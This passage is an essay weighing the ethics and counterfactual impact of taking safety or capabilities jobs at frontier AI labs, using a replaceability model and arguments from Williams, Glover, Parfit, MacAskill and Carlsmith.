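Mowshowitz puts q even lower than 80,000 Hours does. He told them that the labs were in effect hiring everyone above a threshold, so a new capabilities researcher didn't drive anyone else away. If he is right, q is close to zero, B's impact is −2 and C's is −6, even before counting what they could do elsewhere. He conceded that the labs couldn't absorb tens of thousands of qualified people. He also pointed out that OpenAI then had fewer than 1,000 employees, and only some of them worked on its next model, so each of those made up a substantial share of the effort. The labs have since grown several times over, which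 weakens this second point. Threshold hiring is still plausible for exceptional researchers, but less so for ordinary engineers.

He also rejected the reasoning "I will be less bad" as self-deception. In terms of the formula, he doubted B's estimate of the values gap. B has an interest in believing the gap is large, and nobody can check the estimate.

But Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to take a genuine safety role at a lab, provided the work didn't turn into capabilities work, so he would treat A differently from B and C. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether he would add one person to OpenAI's capabilities team if that also added an equally able person to its alignment team. Neither was confident, but Mowshowitz guessed that this was a bad trade and Wiblin suspected that it was a good one. Mowshowitz argued that alignment researchers at different organisations work as one large pool,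 while OpenAI's capabilities team was advancing the frontier largely alone. Wiblin had argued earlier that one person adds proportionally more to the smaller field. With the invented values of 8 for A and −6 for C, the trade gains 2, whereas Mowshowitz's guess implies that C does more harm than A does good.

### Whether lab safety work is good at all

Other critics think A's work is worth far less than 8. Remmelt Ellen gives four reasons in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. The first is that safety researchers can't catch up with engineers who keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the world. If so, the good in v(h, L) is close to zero. The second is that methods for inspecting and aligning models help turn them into products, and research on dangerous capabilities can inspire colleagues to build them, which adds harm to the same term.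 The third is that competitive pressure lets managers reassign researchers to work they never signed up for, so v(h, L) may fall after the hire has joined. The fourth is that visible safety work helps a lab recruit idealists and reassure politicians, an effect that belongs in S.

A commenter replied that if a concerned researcher declines, someone less skilled and less motivated by safety will do the job, and the lab will still use the work to look responsible. The commenter extended the argument to capabilities jobs, where somebody else would do the work about as well but without the same beliefs. The extended argument passes the consistency test because it assumes equal skill and different values. But the commenter doesn't address where the displaced engineer goes, which in B's case was enough to turn a benefit into a loss.

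Ellen would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join the labs. The two therefore agree that the concerned researcher is better qualified than the next candidate, but disagree about whether that is a reason to join. If safety staff mainly make a dangerous company look trustworthy, a capable and sincere researcher does more harm than a weak one, just as C does more harm than a slower engineer. If the research itself reduces risk, that ability is a reason to join.

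The respectability that a safety-minded hire lends a lab may also be replaceable. Much of what labs do after a model's initial training is meant to make it follow instructions, avoid flattering people or stop cheating on tasks. Most of the people who do this work aren't especially worried about catastrophe, so a lab could continue it, and describe it to politicians as alignment research, even if every worried researcher left. A single hire would then add very little to the lab's reputation. This defence of joining is weaker for a famous researcher, whose name itself reassures people.

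The strictest critics tell every engineer who asks to stay away from frontier labs, including those who would work only on safety. This advice could be right even if lab safety work does some good. If A's work were worth 1 instead of 8, the next candidate's were also worth 1, and A had an outside option worth 3, A's impact would be −2 − q. The critics rate the alternatives highly, arguing that policy work is urgent and neglected, and that anyone good enough for a lab to hire can already do good research elsewhere. They also think a new employee has little chance of changing the lab's direction or getting the access a useful whistleblower would need, so they put the values gap near zero.

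Advice never to join a frontier lab needs a stronger premise than advice that joining is usually a mistake, because it has to hold even for the best post at the most careful lab, when the applicant has a poor outside option and the post might otherwise stay empty. The critics support it mainly with the belief that no lab is on course to solve alignment. Their opponents reply that many people who fear catastrophe don't share this belief, and that if labs can make progress on alignment, the benefit of one more researcher there easily exceeds the harm of any acceleration. This dispute is about the value of v(h, L), so evidence about hiring can't resolve it.

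### The lab's sign and the hire's sign

In a footnote, Carlsmith explains why a lab's overall value doesn't settle whether to work there. He says a new employee should by default expect to strengthen the institution's existing direction, which makes joining a harmful institution harmful. But he thinks one person's work can push the other way strongly enough to outweigh this. He thinks, for example, that Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez are right to work on AI safety at Anthropic. He offers this as an intuition and does not attempt an estimate.

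The formula partly supports his view, because it doesn't include the lab's total effect. A lab may do far more harm than good, and a particular evaluator may still prevent some of that harm. But the default he describes still applies to most jobs. A recruiter or salesperson helps the whole company grow, so their work is good or bad according to whether that growth is good or bad.

80,000 Hours takes a similar view and recommends avoiding these general roles unless the applicant trusts the lab enough to "feel awesome" about it as a force for good. It was less cautious in *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* (2023), the earlier edition of its guide, where it expected many roles that advance capabilities, especially junior ones, to be harmless or even beneficial. It reserved its strongest warnings for jobs such as training efficiency, marketing and fundraising. The 2024 update extended the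 warning to the vast majority of jobs. 80,000 Hours had changed its mind about v(h, L) for ordinary staff, and someone who accepts that change should also switch whether they count replaceability for or against taking those jobs.

### One refusal or many

Ellen also objects to treating the choice as an individual one, and asks what would happen if a whole community stopped recommending these jobs. A large enough group can change q. Suppose a lab has 20 safety posts and 30 acceptable candidates, 25 of whom belong to the same community. If one member declines, the lab has plenty of others to choose from, and q is close to one. If all 25 decline, the lab can fill only five posts, so q averages 0.25.

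Whether this supports a boycott depends on what the posts are worth. For a post like A's, with nothing else counted, a refusal loses 2 units of benefit when q is 1 and 6.5 when q is 0.25. For a post like C's, a lone refusal achieves nothing, but each refusal in the group prevents 4.5 units of harm. So people who think lab safety work is harmful are right that refusing together does much more than refusing alone, and for the same reason people who think it is useful should worry more about a boycott than about a lone refusal. Carlsmith mentions that, under some approaches to decision-making, people should account for correlations between their own choice and other people's. An applicant who expects many similar people to follow the same reasoning might then use the lower q even without an organised boycott.

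### What an applicant can find out

Todd advised applicants to ask the employer what it would do if they declined. A hiring manager who wants a candidate to accept has a reason to say that nobody else will do, so it is more useful to ask how long the post has been open and what happened the last time somebody turned down an offer from the team. The applicant should concentrate on the comparison with the next candidate if the manager made another offer within a week, and on the value of the work itself if the manager kept searching for eight months.

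The manager probably won't identify the runner-up, but can usually say whether the other finalists came from rival labs, safety organisations or ordinary software companies. That information matters more for B than a precise estimate of q, because a displaced engineer who goes to a rival can cancel everything B achieves by being careful.

The applicant can also ask which decisions the last person in the post made alone, and what happened when a manager disagreed with one of them. An applicant who can't name any decision they would make differently from an ordinary colleague has no grounds for claiming B's values gap. Current staff may give too rosy an answer, so 80,000 Hours recommends looking at expensive commitments, such as major spending and corporate deals, instead of statements. Former employees can provide a check, though those who left angry may be too critical.

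Expert 1 told 80,000 Hours that applicants could often shift a job towards safety projects, and should ask specifically about working with the safety team rather than assume they must choose between a pure capabilities role and no role. Expert 9 advised looking at the team and the type of work as well as the organisation, because some companies with a poor reputation have teams that care about alignment, and some that talk a lot about safety have large teams speeding up capabilities. Expert 5, who opposed work at the frontier altogether, advised people taking other AI jobs to get a clear statement that the company will keep its research closed. An applicant to a lab could ask for a similar statement about results that would help competitors catch up.

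A good answer on the day of the offer may not stay true. To test Ellen's warning about reassignment, an applicant can ask how many people who joined the team two years ago still do the work they were hired for. The 2023 guide from 80,000 Hours recommends saving enough to live on for 6 to 12 months, so that an employee can afford to leave. Being able to leave limits the loss if the job turns out to be harmful.

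Applicants should also ask the employer offering their outside option what it would do without them. A's outside option was worth 3, but if the nonprofit offering it could hire someone else who would do work worth 2 there and otherwise do nothing for safety, A gives up only 1 by going to the lab. A's impact in the second version of the example then rises from 5 − 6q to 7 − 6q, and A should take the lab job even if the lab would certainly fill it without A.

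## Whether "someone else would do it" excuses harmful work

Taking a job whose work is harmful can reduce harm overall. B, the careful engineer in the earlier example, might do some harm at the lab but keep out somebody who would do more. That doesn't necessarily make it permissible for B to take the job. Philosophers have argued about choices like this for more than fifty years, usually with weapons research as the example.

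### George and the weapons laboratory

The standard case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. In the version given in Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, his health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone without such scruples, who will do the research with much more zeal.

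In the formula, the fill probability q is one, George's outside option is unemployment, and the next candidate would do more harm than he would. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce, should tell him to accept the job, but Williams thought this was the wrong answer.

Williams began with a doctrine he called negative responsibility, under which George is responsible for the worse outcome if he refuses knowing that refusal will lead to it. Williams objected that this leaves out the person who would act if George refused. In his second case, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. Williams thought it misleading to describe Jim as affecting the world through Pedro, because Pedro has intentions of his own and nothing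 Jim does makes him shoot.

People also have commitments, by which Williams meant projects and causes they identify with deeply, such as the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. A utilitarian has to treat a commitment like this as one source of satisfaction among many, and abandon it whenever doing so would increase the total. Williams thought it absurd to ask this of someone who has built his life around a cause, just because other people's plans make the total higher without it. It would separate him from his own actions and turn him into a channel through which everyone's wishes produce the best result. Williams called this an attack on a person's integrity, meaning the connection between what people do and what they care about most, not their honesty or reputation.

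Williams thought that a utilitarian who offered to include George's distress in the calculation would miss the point. If accepting the job is right, then by utilitarian standards the distress is irrational and should count for little or nothing. But George experiences it as the thought that the work is wrong, not as a discomfort to weigh against others, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that the thought is mistaken.

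Williams accepted that it may sometimes be right to do something terrible to prevent something worse. He suspected that Jim should shoot, but not simply because fewer people would die. He asked whether it matters that Jim's captives are real people standing in front of him, while other potential victims may be hypothetical, distant or not yet born. If it does matter, most lab applicants are closer to George than to Jim, because they can't point to a particular person they would save by displacing a less careful engineer. Someone who thinks that future lives count just as much will find this difference irrelevant.

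### The scientist who makes no difference

Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, discusses a weapons scientist who says that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Most people distrust this excuse, partly because a hired killer or a concentration camp guard could use it equally well. But it is hard for consequentialists to refute, because they judge acts only by their results. Glover looks for a reply they could accept.

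Glover separated the "someone else would do it" excuse from the claim that one person's act makes too little difference to count. To test the second claim, he imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they have moral doubts. The villagers' lunches are now a hundred bowls of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone, but the villagers are as hungry as after the first raid. Glover concluded that harms too small to notice must count as fractions of a noticeable harm. Each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of a hundred lunches, which is one lunch, as in the first raid.

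An engineer at a lab of 5,000 people therefore can't dismiss the harm just because each person's share is tiny. But the bandit example doesn't refute the argument from replaceability. If one bandit had stayed at home, each villager would have kept a bean only if no other bandit had been waiting to take his place.

Glover doubted that asking "What if everyone did the same?" helps a consequentialist answer the excuse that someone else would do the work. He relied on an argument by the philosopher David Lyons that the question has to describe the act fully. The question is then what would happen if every scientist who would otherwise be replaced by someone equally qualified worked on chemical weapons, rather than if every scientist did. The answer is the same as for one scientist considered alone. A less complete description can give a different answer, but it may also give dangerous advice.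 For example, a country that ignored how its rivals would respond might disarm alone and be destroyed.

Glover found more promise in the side effects of taking the job. A scientist who refuses the job on principle makes the research slightly less respectable among colleagues and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite, whereas one who applies and fails to get the job will probably just complain about the shortage of posts. Accepting the job gives up the benefits of refusing, and that loss belongs in S in the formula.

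He also considered a scientist who takes the job planning to work as slowly as possible without getting fired. This is close to the utilitarian case for George, which is that he would do the job less well than his rival. Glover warned that someone who lies all day at work may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. He may also come to feel disgusted with himself, even if he still believes his reasons were good. B faces the same danger if being careful means quietly delaying the work, but a manager who openly argues for another week of testing does not.

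But side effects don't always outweigh the reasons to take the job. Glover imagined an obscure scientist with a large family, little influence and almost no chance of other work, and conceded that the consequences might then favour accepting. Many people would still refuse, on what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objected that other people usually suffer when someone refuses in order to avoid taking part in a wrong. He thought we can admire the character of someone who can't bring himself to shoot a captive and still think he made the wrong choice. He had less sympathy for a man who explains that he has read Williams and must preserve his integrity, even though shooting the captive would save nineteen lives.

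Glover also replied directly to Williams, arguing that someone revolted by medical experiments on animals may think about their benefits and decide that the first reaction was excessive, without losing any integrity. This is true of feelings that change on reflection, but it is a weaker answer to George, who may have considered all the consequences and still be committed to having no part in making such weapons.

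### What people do together

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that an act which harms nobody when considered alone may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If either had held fire, he would have died anyway, so neither of them makes a difference to whether he lives. If only the difference each person makes counted, neither would have done anything wrong by killing him, which is absurd.

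Both gunmen fire, however, whereas only one candidate takes a job. The next candidate was only willing to take it, so the two don't harm anyone together. The argument fits a lab's whole staff better, because a lab that could replace any one of them may not be able to replace them all at once. Suppose 100 engineers build a dangerous model, and only 60 others could have done the work. If 60 people are too few to build the model, none of the 100 can excuse what they did together by pointing to a replacement. The argument would be much weaker if the lab had 1,000 suitable people in reserve.

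### MacAskill's defence of controversial careers

In the paper that introduced Sophie the charity worker, MacAskill also defended taking a morally controversial job to donate the salary. His examples included petrochemicals, arms and some kinds of finance. He excluded what he called reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. He asked which career a person has most altruistic reason to choose, not which is obligatory. Replaceability matters here as it does in the general case for earning to give, because these jobs attract many applicants who would do roughly the same harm and donate little.

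The objection from harm compares taking a harmful job to fund donations to killing one patient so that her organs can save five others. MacAskill replied that the comparison often fails. Suppose Sophie becomes a petrochemical engineer. Her work adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, which harms everyone slightly, but her replacement would have added at least as much. Nobody is worse off because she took the job, and her donations make some people better off. He argued that all of the world's poorest people would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation. He compared her to Jim, who shoots a captive whom Pedro would have killed anyway.

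A trader who speculates on wheat is a harder case. She will make different trades from her replacement, so she will harm some people whom her replacement would not have harmed. MacAskill relied on the distinction between intending harm and foreseeing it as a side effect. If she does less harm than her replacement, she resembles someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. If she does as much harm or more, she resembles a pilot who bombs an ammunition factory knowing that civilians nearby will die. The benefit must then be much larger than the harm, and saving 101 civilians would not justify killing 100. MacAskill's real-life example was Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

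MacAskill accepted for the sake of argument that Williams was right about George, but thought few people choosing a career are in George's position. Many students don't yet have deep commitments that such a job would violate. Others hold commitments based on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate oil companies for damaging the climate without realising that working for one and donating the salary could reduce the damage. Friedrich Engels, a communist, worked for a capitalist firm in a job he hated to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thought this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

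Whether that reply works depends on what the person is committed to. George is wrong to refuse if his only aim is to reduce the number of chemical weapons in the world, but MacAskill's argument does not show that a commitment to not making them himself is mistaken.

The petrochemical example fits frontier AI better than the wheat example, because a global catastrophe would threaten much the same people no matter which engineer helped cause it. But the defence works only for an engineer who does no more harm than the next candidate would.

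### The hitman and the banker

The 80,000 Hours article in which Todd retracted part of the replaceability argument also gives a counterexample. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong for another person to shoot the victim first, even though the victim dies either way and the counterfactual impact is about zero. A non-consequentialist can say this is wrong because the victim has a right not to be killed by anyone, and the hitman's readiness to violate that right doesn't release others from respecting it.

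A consequentialist can partly explain why shooting first is wrong. Nobody can be certain that the hitman will fire, and if there is a 5% chance that he will change his mind, shooting first takes that chance of survival from the victim. Anyone willing to shoot for no reason is also dangerous to have around. But if the death is certain and the act has no other effects, a strict consequentialist has to say that shooting first makes nothing worse. People who can't accept this have good reason to think there is more to right and wrong than counterfactual impact.

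But there is no benefit in the hitman case. Jim would also be killing someone who would have died anyway, yet even Williams leaned towards shooting because nineteen other people would live. So the hitman case shows that an act can be wrong even if it makes no difference, but not that a large benefit could never justify a harmful job.

80,000 Hours also warned that harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to do the same. MacAskill recognised that wealthy colleagues might corrupt a donor, and suggested declaring one's intentions publicly or signing a legally binding deed to give. These precautions protect donations better than they protect judgement, because outsiders can check whether an engineer has donated half her salary but not whether she is still as worried as when she joined. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to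 leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. He still decided to accept shares for the time being, though he acknowledged that they would give him a stake in the company's commercial success.

*If you want to do the most good, maybe you shouldn't work for Wall Street*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog, objects that replaceability could justify anything, from dealing drugs to dropping a nuclear bomb. MacAskill had argued that a morally sensitive person couldn't bring herself to pursue a reprehensible career, and that doing so would give philanthropy a bad name. The post replies that people who thought of themselves as good have committed horrendous crimes. The Colombian drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses, schools and health centres. Reputation doesn't separate banking from drug dealing either, because many people despise bankers and some admire drug dealers.

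The post deliberately leaves aside MacAskill's non-consequentialist reasons, which he thought weighed much more heavily against being a hit man than against being a trader. It therefore shows only that any limit on his position has to come from something other than replaceability. The post's remarks about self-deception may matter more for lab applicants. A banker who donates can count the lives she saves but can hardly estimate the harm she does. She also feels wholly responsible for the good, while she shares responsibility for the harm with the rest of the industry. Similarly, a safety-minded engineer can list the risky decisions she has opposed but will find it much harder to say how much she has sped up the lab.

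In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed that reprehensible careers involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of rights, and that replaceability can't excuse those acts. He proposed that it can count when a job does harm only indirectly, through a system in which many people take part. The post's author replied with a case in which ten hitmen each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill. Together the doses kill him, and the job still seems reprehensible. The case combines Glover's beans with Parfit's gunmen, and it suggests that a serious wrong doesn't become merely controversial when many people share in it.

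Cholbi, in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, also holds that some jobs are wrong in themselves, such as developing more lethal microbes for warfare, though he admits that a precise criterion is hard to find. Among the remaining jobs, he thinks people need only do their fair share to improve the world. He imagines Gina, a biochemist who turns down a job lobbying for a drug that could prolong the lives of hundreds of premature babies a year, because she prefers university research that will do some good. Several of her classmates could do the lobbying, so Cholbi sees no reason why she in particular must. Here replaceability excuses someone from doing good rather than excusing harm. If he is right, a safety-minded applicant may turn down a lab even when joining would do more good, as long as she does her fair share elsewhere.

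### When many applicants reason alike

An applicant who compares joining with declining usually assumes that others' choices stay the same. That may be wrong if many applicants share her worries and reason as she does. Suppose a lab has ten posts and only fourteen people can do the work. Ten are worried engineers who would each do 4 units of harm if hired. The other four are unconcerned and would each do 6. The lab prefers to hire the worried engineers.

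| Worried engineers who decline | Unconcerned engineers hired | Empty posts | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 48 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

If the other nine join, an engineer who declines increases the total harm by 2 units. All ten may therefore join for good reasons and together do 40 units of harm, when the total would have been 24 if they had all declined. A partial refusal can be worse than none, and refusing reduces the harm only if at least seven of the ten do it.

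The engineers could solve this by talking to each other. Once four have declined, the lab has no replacements left, and each further refusal prevents 4 units of harm. An engineer who trusts the others to decline therefore has an ordinary consequentialist reason to decline too. Glover described similar effects as spirals, in which the number of people who visibly do something affects how many others do it. A few public refusals might start a spiral, though he warned that people usually can't tell where one begins or how fast it will grow.

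If the engineers can't talk, the answer depends on a dispute in decision theory. On one view, an engineer should treat her own decision as evidence of what people who reason like her will decide. Suppose there is a probability c that the other nine will all choose as she does, and that otherwise all nine will join. If she joins, the total harm is 40 in either case. If she declines, the expected harm is:

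24c + 42(1 − c) = 42 − 18c

This is less than 40 when c is above one ninth, so a modest correlation is enough to change her decision. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because her choice doesn't cause anyone else's. They would tell her to estimate how many of the others will decline, and to decline herself only if her estimate is at least four.

Both views depend on what other people will actually do, not on what would happen if everybody declined, so correlated choice avoids Glover's objection about the country that disarms alone. Correlated choice also makes no difference if the lab has enough unconcerned people in reserve. With ten of them instead of four, a refusal by all the worried engineers would raise the harm from 40 to 60.

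Carlsmith made a similar point about companies in reply to people who see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma and think Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every developer to follow. He said that some developers say they will press ahead whatever anyone else does. Their choices aren't correlated with Anthropic's, so its restraint would not be evidence of theirs. For the same reason, an applicant should count only people who might really be persuaded by the reasoning that persuades her.

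Carlsmith also mentioned the idea of acting on the policy one would have chosen from a position of greater ignorance, which might support a stricter rule than case-by-case judgement. Suppose ten engineers each join because they believe they will do less harm than the next candidate, who would do 6 units. Three are right and do 4 each. The other seven work faster than they realise and do 7 each. Together they do 61 units of harm, while their replacements would have done 60. An engineer who can't tell which group she belongs to has a consequentialist reason to follow a rule against harmful work, even though the rule gives the wrong answer for three of the ten.

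### Capabilities work and safety research

80,000 Hours appeals to common-sense morality when it discusses jobs at frontier labs. It sees a strong moral case against applicants doing work they believe is harmful overall, even if the work would get done either way. The guide doesn't develop this argument, and common sense also approves of Schindler. The objection also doesn't rule out every job at a harmful company. 80,000 Hours thinks people in safety, security and governance roles can reduce risk even if their employer is making things more dangerous overall.

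A variation on George's case shows why the distinction is reasonable and where it may fail. Suppose the weapons laboratory offers him a job designing the ventilation that keeps nerve agents out of a nearby town. If the laboratory would operate anyway, his work protects people without helping to make a weapon. If inspectors would close the laboratory unless it had safe ventilation, his work allows the weapons research to continue.

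Safety research can resemble either version. A researcher who discovers that a model is hiding dangerous behaviour, at a lab that would have released it anyway, is like George protecting the town. One whose work makes a model easier to sell, or persuades officials to allow a launch, is also helping the company do what she objects to. She foresees that harm but doesn't intend it, and by MacAskill's bombing comparison, the benefit has to be much larger than the harm. Parfit's argument gives a similar result. Safety researchers are among the people who together cause the harm if the lab couldn't have released the model without them, but it is hard to count them if it would have built and released the same model without any safety researchers.

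Some people think it is never acceptable to do work that speeds up AI while nobody has a plan to make it safe. 80,000 Hours reports this stricter view but doesn't share it. The view would rule out a good deal of alignment research, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, but would allow research that exposes a danger without making models more useful.

Carlsmith wrote that even if working at a harmful institution has good consequences, it may still be impermissible on deontological grounds, meaning that it breaks a moral rule that doesn't depend on the results. He didn't try to settle the question in general. His intuition is that some safety staff at harmful companies are right to be there, on both consequentialist and deontological grounds, but that won't convince someone with the opposite intuition.

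Carlsmith's view of the companies is much harsher. He thinks that the technology they are building has at least a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. In his opinion, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may build it anyway. Both a company and its employees can use this excuse. A capabilities engineer who accepts Carlsmith's estimate of the risk needs to argue that rivals would have made the same advance or that another engineer would have done the same work. A safety researcher needs neither argument if her work reduces the danger no matter who builds the technology.

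To someone who thinks imposing that risk violates people's rights, capabilities work is closer to the ten hitmen's job than to the wheat trader's. On this view, B's greater care doesn't make the work permissible, just as a hitman can't justify taking a contract by promising to cause less pain. A consequentialist will answer that the people at risk would prefer B to the engineer who would otherwise get the job, and that B's refusal would protect only B's conscience. This answer requires B to be right about the next candidate, where that person would go instead, and how much B would speed up the lab. If B is wrong about any of these, the consequentialist may have to condemn the job too.
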